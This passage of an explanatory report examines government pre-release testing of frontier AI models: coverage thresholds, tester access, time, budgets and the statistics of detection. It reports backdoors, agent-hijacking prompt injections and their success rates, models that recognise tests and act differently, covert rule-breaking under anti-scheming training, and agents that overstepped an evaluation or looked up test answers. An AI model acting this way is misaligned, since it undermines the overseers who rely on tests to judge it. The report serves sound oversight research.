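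| What happened | What the public could infer if it knew |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the classified threshold, and the process ended there | It did less well than an unknown score on a test of cyber skills |
| The model was covered, and officials had access for a few days without finding a serious problem | It is strong at hacking, and a short look at it turned up nothing more |
| Officials found problems, and the developer fixed them | The review helped, if the repairs worked |
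| Officials found problems, and the developer disputed them and went ahead | Somebody in government had unresolved concerns |
| The 30 days ended before officials had finished | Nobody knows what the remaining work would have found |

The same sentence would be true in all five cases, so on its own it can support only performative reassurance. The second case also contradicts what most listeners would assume. A model designated as a covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities the NSA Director judged to be unusually advanced, so a company that advertised the designation would be telling the public that its product could be a powerful weapon.

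The order doesn't support some readings of the statement. It gives no reason to think that anyone tested the model for help with biological or chemical weapons, or checked whether it stays within its instructions. Officials with 30 days of access might well have looked at these things, and the Commerce Department's centre has separate agreements to do such work, but a company that relies on those tests should name them. The statement also can't mean that the government licensed the model, because the order disclaims that power. Nor does it cover later versions. Sacks said that the framework was for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not for "incremental version numbers of existing models". His reading isn't in the text, but if officials follow it, GPT-6.2 Astra may never have gone to them. A bill introduced in Congress in November would require access again after "substantial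 modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Choosing which models to test

A claim about tested models also gives no information about how many dangerous models were never tested. Lawmakers have mostly based the threshold for testing on either the amount of computation used to train a model or what the model can do.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which developers normally have to evaluate a model for systemic risks, but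 well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the previous federal rules and in California's vetoed bill SB 1047. A developer can calculate the number before training starts, and an official can check it against records of expensive hardware, without the two having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

The line is a weak test because computation is only loosely related to danger. De Mooy lists three ways around the line. First, developers can arrange their training to stay under it. Second, better methods can make it obsolete. If training became three times as efficient, a model that had needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵, and would fall below the American line with its abilities unchanged. Third, a small amount of training at the end can add a dangerous skill. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 1% to teach the model to find software flaws would still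 be under 10²⁶. The line also catches large models that are harmless, which wastes testers' time but doesn't endanger anyone.

A capability threshold, such as the one in the order, comes closer to the actual concern because it would cover a small model that is very good at hacking, however little its training cost. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Before release, only the developer can supply the model, so under a voluntary scheme a company that doesn't take part gets no designation. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. A threshold for cyber skills also misses all other abilities, so a model with mediocre cyber skills and an excellent grasp of virology would not be covered.

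Officials can narrow the field further when they apply the rule. The news site Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would concentrate on the leading American products and exempt cheaper software. Exempting cheaper models would make sense if they were always weaker, but a capability threshold is supposed to determine that by measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

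The two methods work better together. De Mooy, who calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk", would use a public screen based on computation or listed abilities to tell developers when to expect a review, followed by classified tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the key lengths at which encryption software came under the rules and kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy would also check for major changes after training and allow the criteria to be updated. This combination would still miss dangers that arise only when several models work together, unless the screen also applied to whole systems.

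### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy wrote her questions in August 2026 to test the finished framework. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer each one, but the text of the order contains only part of the answers.

1. What makes a model covered? The order names cyber capability and the official who decides, but gives no level and no standard of evidence. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted the range of models among the things outsiders did not know.
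2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? The limit is 30 days, and Sacks says these are calendar days. The order does not state when the count begins, whether officials can extend it, or what follows if they have not finished.
3. Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria? Developers and the government choose together. There are no criteria in the order, a gap that the Federation of American Scientists would have NIST fill. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100.
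4. What can a developer do if it believes a determination is wrong? The order provides no appeal, and its closing section denies that it creates any right that a party could enforce against the government.
5. What will the public be told, and when? The order does not require officials to publish anything, and the White House has kept the framework itself private, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported.

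These are mostly questions about fair procedure. A framework could address all five and still rely on a benchmark too easy to reveal anything, and the right of appeal would protect developers more directly than the public. Under the second question, De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of a fixed set of outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. If officials announced which outcome applied, anyone judging a public claim of "completed review" would learn something about the model. She also proposes that a model may be released by default when time expires. That makes the announcement even more important, because outsiders otherwise couldn't tell whether a review had ended in "proceed" or run out of time.

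### The "head start" defence

Semafor's columnist argues that the secret framework's real use is to give officials "a head start on what's coming", which they can use for both cyberattack and defence and would naturally want to keep private. He thinks critics have misunderstood this purpose. Nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe, he says, because researchers do not fully understand how models work, and safety testing depends on lessons from past failures. He compares the present to aviation in the 1920s, decades before regulation and engineering made flying safe. In his view, the government has no good test to hide.

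The order's text supports much of this. Its stated policy is to modernise government and private systems and harden them against outside threats. Other provisions create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws, and direct agencies to help hospitals, banks and local utilities access cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A limit of 30 days before partners receive the model also suits an early warning better than a thorough examination. The argument about certification is weaker, because a test can usefully detect one danger without proving a model safe in general.

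Early access to a model could protect people. If officials learn in August that a new model can break into a common type of water-pump controller, and utilities repair the controllers before the model goes on sale in September, the public is safer. But this protection comes from the repairs, and the model is as capable as before. Early access was useful here because the model was dangerous. Officials could use their 30 days productively whether a model was harmless or alarming, and the developer would not need to change anything before release in either case.

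Anyone who accepts this defence therefore can't also cite the review as evidence that a model is safe to use. In July, however, Altman praised officials for wanting to release models quickly "but with a high level of safety", and said that companies with powerful models need to be confident in their safety claims. The government may be pursuing both safety and a head start for defenders, and Altman's account of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials did more than watch. If so, the safety work has to meet the usual requirements for a safety test, including a named version, a named risk and a result that would have counted as bad. Evidence for the head start would include how many days the defenders had, which systems they repaired in that time, and how many remained exposed when the model came out.

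## Checking the testers' access, time and expertise

A reader who knows which model a government tested, and for what danger, next needs to know what access the testers had. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing this. At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, which meant they could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Some testers now get more access, but rarely all they would need to support the conclusions people draw from their work.

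### What each kind of access adds

Testers must use the public product to assess the risk that its safeguards will fail in ordinary use. A developer may give officials a special version over a special connection, and a filter that works there can be missing or misconfigured in the app that customers use. Anyone can test the public product without permission, but only after release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that limits on the number of questions testers can ask can prevent them from collecting enough answers for a reliable result.

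The product's safeguards also hide what the model could do without them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive work that Fable blocks. Someone who tested only Fable would learn how well its safeguards work but little about the underlying model's abilities. To assess the danger from a stolen model, or from a user who gets past the filters, testers need a version with reduced safeguards, like those that CAISI often receives. Developers can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that UK AISI had tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with the cyber filters disabled.

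Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it are more likely to recognise a model that can do a dangerous task but holds back. From the answer alone, that model looks the same as one that can't do the task. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, though, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them, as Casper and colleagues note.

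Model internals are the numbers inside the model, including its weights (the values that training sets) and its activations (the values it computes while working on a particular question). Testers need them above all to look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester can't realistically find the phrase by guessing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and trying a million a day would take hundreds of trillions of years. With the internals, a tester can calculate which changes to a question push the model towards bad behaviour, and search in that direction. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and then trying them on the closed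 ones.

Testers who can also fine-tune a model can look for dormant abilities, because further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training. But methods for reading a model's internals are still immature, and a search that finds no backdoor doesn't prove that there is none. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tested any closed model with full internal access. Testers don't need anyone's permission to look inside a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose cyber skills UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed.

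Even complete access to the model does not include its history. Training records can show whether somebody planted harmful material in the text the model learned from. Incident records can show whether the model has already misbehaved inside the company, perhaps under conditions that outside testers might not think to recreate. The company's own test results let outsiders concentrate on what the company missed. Companies sometimes offer an assurance in place of the records. For example, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as minimal disclosure because the evaluator can't check them.

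Interviews with staff help testers assess whether a company follows its own rules. A written policy may require a safety team to approve each release, but a manager may waive the requirement whenever a launch date is close, perhaps without leaving a record. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors ask who wrote the company's safety documents and what incentives the writers had. The answers also help auditors decide how far to trust the documents.

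Simple tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But its larger argument is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, because black-box tests are necessary but not enough for some dangers. A developer also cannot make up for withholding one kind of access by granting another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor is very hard to find through questions and answers alone, even for evaluators who have the whole training dataset.

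The best-documented case of deeper government access is the testing of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI and AISI evaluated several versions of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get round a model's refusals, before it deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes details of how their safeguards work, their known weaknesses and the scores that the filters assign. This access was enough for a serious attempt to break the filters, but it would not have shown the institutes how either company trained its models or decided to release them.

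### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), a scale of how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. Auditors at higher levels see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For a few weeks or months: several versions of one system, with filters on or off, their visible reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Standard methods turned up no glaring problem in this system |
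| AAL-2, moderate | For months at least: some model internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company ran the tests it reports and followed its release rules in the cases examined |
| AAL-3, high | For years: the internals of every model, training data, internal messages about safety, and any member of staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | For example, the company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
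| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: all of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the best-resourced experts | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be "the peak of current practices in AI". Most outside assessments fell short of it because the evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but might become so in 2027 with large investments soon, though they call both dates uncertain.

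They also estimate that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for private auditors of whole companies, and a government test of one model may not be an audit in their sense. The scale is still useful for checking what officials and companies claim. An honest AAL-1 statement would be that in three weeks of remote access, the testers found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This statement specifies the period, the access and the danger, and includes no assurance about the company. An auditor at this level can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and would probably miss deliberate concealment. A minister who says that testing has shown a company to be trustworthy is therefore claiming at least AAL-2, and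 AAL-3 if the claim is meant to be reliable even when a company has something to hide.

Access labels can mislead because researchers define them differently. Brundage and colleagues count logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word, as part of "black-box" access in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count them as "grey-box", or partial internal, access. A list of what the testers received is therefore more informative than the name of an access level.

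### Days of access

The time testers had is easier to check than the depth of their access, because a reader needs only two dates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have recently had much less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before the launch. That left five business days, a quarter of the EU figure. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week. For the joint British and American evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the length of access only as "a limited period".

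Private evaluators have worked on similar schedules. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, or four days per version if it divided the time equally. So even if testers had a month, it also matters whether the developer replaced the model during that time.

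The 30 calendar days in Executive Order 14409 contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about the same as the European minimum.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but usually have no time to design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. Deeper access can save some of this time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, but the calculation doesn't cover the many other ways the model could word the same dangerous advice.

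A standing team with its tests ready can also do useful work quickly. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released findings six days after the announcement and that security experts cited them widely. The institute already knew how to measure a model's cyber skill, but a week is much less adequate for assessing a danger that nobody has tested for before.

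The number of days also means little without the number of testers. Four testers working for five days have 20 person-days, while ten testers working for 20 days have 200. Readers can't calculate this total from public reports that give dates but no team size.

Sometimes testers get no time with a model before its launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving UK AISI access beforehand, although it did give access to similar American organisations. It was the first time the institute had no part in the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. UK AISI could still study the model later, but eWeek notes that its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch. Access to earlier models therefore doesn't establish that a government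 had access to the latest one.

### Money, staff and the count of evaluations

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ mainly because of a loan. AP's ratio of eight to one is based on only the American centre's regular appropriation of $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, gives the centre about $15 million and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. The larger figure includes half of a separate $10 million that the centre is borrowing over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and $90 million. The $15 million figure better reflects what the American centre can spend this year, but the $10 million figure is a better guide to what it can count on, because the loan will run out.

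The appropriation has not grown in three years, while the models have become far more capable. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that the government has trouble recruiting testers, who could easily earn more at private companies.

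Avcıoğlu (2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, only some of them of unreleased models. The count doesn't show how deep the evaluations were, but the budget sets a rough limit. Appropriations for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 came to $30 million. Had the centre spent all of that on 40 evaluations, each would have cost an average of $750,000, which falls between the estimates of Brundage and colleagues for AAL-1 and AAL-2. The true average must have been lower, because the centre also works on standards and had not finished the 2026 fiscal year. It may have spent heavily on a few models and little on the rest, and companies or other agencies may have contributed staff and computing power. Still, the appropriations could not have paid for 40 deep examinations.

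A comparable running total for the British institute is harder to find. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. But Transformer puts the institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, as saying that it has more overall capacity.

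The published results support the same conclusion. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, which makes this evidence weaker. Small teams can also be very good. In July 2026 CAISI employed Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer writes that its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. But a small team loses more when somebody leaves. AP reported departures in November, and CAISI has had no permanent head since its second director of 2026 left.

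### When a test needs specialists

Machine-learning researchers can run most tests of AI models, but for some dangers they can't judge the answers. In biology, a model may produce a fluent laboratory procedure that would fail in practice, and a software engineer would not see why. The same engineer might be alarmed by material that any student could find in a textbook. Only someone with laboratory experience can recognise which advice would get a beginner past a step where beginners normally fail.

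Cyber tests are easier to score, since a program can check whether the model reached its target in a simulated network. Interpreting the score still requires people who attack or defend real networks, because they know whether the simulated one resembles a well-defended company's and whether the model's methods would have set off an alarm. If the simulation had no defenders, a high score may exaggerate the danger.

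The correct answers to questions about nuclear weapons are largely secret, so only people with security clearances can tell whether a model has got a sensitive detail right. In the United States, most of them work for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. The agreements make such work possible but don't show that it has happened.

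The best public evidence that specialists took part is a report that names their organisation, gives the dates of its testing and describes its work. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 does this for biology. It names SecureBio, gives the dates of its testing and says that SecureBio used its own evaluations. Many reports are vaguer. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, or leave them unnamed. A government may have good reason to withhold its specialists' names, but it could still publish how many took part, from which fields, who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, and how they compared the model's help with what people could already find.

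An institution's connections are weaker evidence of its testers' expertise. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It can evidently call on people who understand real cyber operations, but that doesn't show they worked on any particular test. Who worked on each test matters more because the institute covers many subjects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* ranges from agents and safeguards to loss of control and societal impacts, and a team that is excellent in one of these may be weak in another.

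### The case for limiting access

Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. With fuller access, a dishonest evaluator might reconstruct part of the model, or use a version without safeguards to prepare an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Providing access also takes employees' time and can delay a release, which is expensive when rivals launch new models every few weeks.

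Honest testers can cause harm too. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, UK AISI instructed AI agents to break into simulated networks and gave them live internet access to make the conditions closer to those of a human attacker. In one run, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real, public software project. UK AISI stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It later found 19 cases, across 10 of the 122 runs, in which agents had gone beyond the test. The agents that used OpenAI's models had their cyber filters turned off. Before handing over a model with its filters off, developers can reasonably ask how the tester will contain it.

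Several designs address the worry about theft. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the model stays on the developer's computers and auditors send in analyses to run on it, so they can study its internals without copying them. Auditors can also develop their methods on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive material, they can work in a secure room on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. A few people see the confidential records, stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest, and report only their conclusions.

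These arrangements can also protect the test from the developer, which might otherwise watch officials at work, learn their questions and train its next model to do well on them. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas within a computer chip, could hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but as of January 2026 they had done so only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

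Casper and colleagues make a good comparison between auditors and employees as risks to trade secrets. AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so a departing employee may be more likely than an auditor to take know-how to a competitor. A company that trusts hundreds of staff under confidentiality agreements could bind a handful of auditors in the same way, although it can threaten only its employees with dismissal. Some of the team work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from wider access, but the precedents they cite from finance and nuclear inspection are real.

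Delay is harder to eliminate. A standard contract and a single contact person at the company save some time, but they don't shorten a 20-day test, and the model may change in the meantime. The delay is easier to justify for a model with new and dangerous abilities than for a minor update. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest black-box tests for minor updates and deeper access when a model's abilities have increased sharply. They consider partial internal access, including fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today. Full access to the internals poses more risk, and fewer people have experience of providing it safely.

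The developers' objections therefore justify precautions more often than they justify refusing access. For now, companies can refuse anyway. AP notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit what outside evaluation firms see, or stop using them. Brundage and colleagues would apply a rule from financial auditing to AI. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion and says so in the report.

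## Judging whether the test could have found the danger

Testers with the right model, good access and enough specialists can still miss a danger. The public often hears only that a model passed. The value of a pass depends mainly on the test's detection rate, which is how often it catches a danger that is present. Reports rarely give that rate, but readers can often get a fair idea of whether it was high or low from a description of the test.

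### What a pass is worth

Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous ability, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of models that lack it. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for any current model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The test wrongly flags 80 of the harmless models and passes the other 720. If it detects 90% of the dangerous models, it catches 180 and passes 20. Of the 740 models that pass, 20 (2.7%) are dangerous.

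| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of dangerous models | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Detects 30% of dangerous models | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| Passes every model | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The general formula is

chance of danger after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance of danger before the test, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

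The 30% test catches 60 dangerous models, and its operators could truthfully report each one as a success. But passing it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 16%. A test that every model passes doesn't lower that chance at all, so it gives the public only performative reassurance.

A test can fail some models and still be uninformative. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test fails 10% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, then 180 of the 900 models that pass are dangerous, which is the same 20% as before the test. Passing is evidence of safety only if dangerous models fail more often than harmless ones.

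People who disagree about the starting chance of danger can still agree about the strength of the test. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is one ninth for the 90% test and about seven ninths for the 30% test. Someone who starts at 50% should therefore put the chance of danger at 10% after a pass from the 90% test. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the possible harm. A 2.7% chance might be tolerable for a model that writes rude letters and far too high for one that could help somebody spread a disease.

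### What silence is worth

Often the public hears nothing about a test. Suppose a government uses the 90% test, never announces a pass, and publishes only one in four of its adverse findings. The test raises 260 alarms, 180 for dangerous models and 80 for harmless ones, and the government publishes 65. The public hears nothing about the other 935 models, of which 155 are dangerous. When outsiders hear nothing about a model, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore about 17%, compared with 20% before the test, so they learn almost nothing. Officials who see that the model passed can lower their own estimate to 2.7%.

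If the government instead announced every pass, it would be silent only about the 195 models whose bad results stayed private, and 135 of those, or 69%, would be dangerous. So a reader needs to know what the testers normally publish before concluding anything from silence. If they publish now and then, without a rule, outsiders can't tell which of these calculations applies.

Adverse findings sometimes stay private. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to break several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but the finished report never came out. People familiar with the matter said that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump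 administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The motive is therefore uncertain, but anyone who took the lack of a bad report as good news about those systems was mistaken. This case doesn't show how often reports are withheld, because outsiders can't count the ones they have never heard of.

### How many runs the testers made

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same task, so testers repeat the task and count how often the dangerous behaviour appears. If it doesn't appear in 10 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, 10 clean runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), the conventional cutoff for treating a rate as plausible. With 100 clean runs, the bound falls to about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same bound. Even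 a rate of one in 1,000 matters for a product with millions of users, and ruling out anything higher takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The chance of detecting dangerous behavior also depends on the number of runs. If a model would do something dangerous in 10% of attempts, the behavior has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in 10 runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96% chance in 30 runs. Testers who try each task only once or twice can easily miss it.

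UK AISI, for example, has a cyber range, a simulated company network on which it tests whether models can carry out a whole attack rather than answer questions about one. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

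A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, so the main finding was secure. The success rate is much less certain, because three successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. A user would need about fifteen attempts on average to succeed once at the bottom of that range, and fewer than two at the top. The interval is also too wide to rank models. Another model that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts would have an interval of about 26% to 88%, so the two could be equally capable.

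These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the runs are independent and that the test resembles the real situation. UK AISI's range had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. A thousand more attempts would give a precise success rate for undefended networks but would not show how the model would do against a well-guarded bank.

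### Why tests miss dangers

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do, so that a low score reflects the model rather than a poor test. It depends partly on money. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by researchers at UK AISI, compared seven models on the institute's ranges with different limits on how much text each could process and write. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens took no special skill and improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. The scores are therefore minimums, and a criminal group or foreign government with more to spend might get further than the testers did. Readers can check whether a model's score had levelled off when the testers stopped.

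Whether a test finds a danger also depends on the testers' skill. In January 2025 the American institute, now CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, about attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The strongest attack in an existing set of tests succeeded against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. The institute's staff then worked with British colleagues to design new attacks for that agent, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate across several malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. Officials who had run only the existing tests could have honestly reported that the agent resisted the strongest attack nearly nine times in ten.

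A narrow set of tasks lowers the overall detection rate, however good each task is. Suppose a dangerous model is equally likely to be dangerous in any one of five fields, and testers examine two of them with a 90% detection rate. Their overall detection rate is then 36%, and a pass lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 15%. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers a single field, cyber capability. Tests can also cover too few languages. At the Virginia exercise, according to The Decoder, participants got information about joining terrorist groups from Meta's Llama model by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers who asked only in English could have missed this. Even a broad set of tasks becomes less useful once developers know it, because they can train a model to refuse those requests but leave it willing to answer similar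 ones.

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress that the testers have recorded. UK AISI counts the steps completed on its 32-step range, which showed that the best attempt before Mythos had reached step 22. If the institute had counted only complete takeovers, that attempt would have scored zero, the same as one that stalled at the second step, and officials would have had no sign that a success was close.

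Scores based on the final result also miss harm along the way, as in Kapoor's example of the agent that books a flight. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine sets of tasks and used language models to help search the logs. Some agents had misused credit cards while booking flights. Others had looked up the test online instead of solving the problem. Anyone who checked only the bookings would miss the danger in the credit-card cases, while the lookups would make an agent seem more capable than it was.

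The best way to show that a test has a high detection rate is to try it on models known to have the danger. The airport investigators in effect ran such a trial, because they carried the forbidden items themselves. AI testers can train a model to misbehave, then ask colleagues who don't know which model it is to find it. If no such trial has been run, a reader can at least ask whether any model has ever failed the test, and whether there was other evidence that the model was dangerous.

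### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may make it behave differently in tests than in use. Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could behave well in all of 1,000 runs. Suppose half of the dangerous models in the earlier example recognise the test and pass it for that reason. The detection rate then falls from 90% to 45%, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 2.7% to about 13%.

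In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test. When an example from a test was compared with one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test example the higher probability 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human comparison group reached 92%. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations. Because the researchers asked the models outright, the study doesn't establish whether models would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

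Other evidence comes from models that mention being tested without being asked. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's report on its own testing, recorded such comments in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated search for bad behaviour. This count can be too low, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI found a sign of this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which examined whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked.

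This awareness also affects behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training method intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models believing they were being tested, but the researchers could not say how much.

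A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that concludes it is in a harmless simulation may agree to something it would refuse if it believed the situation was real.

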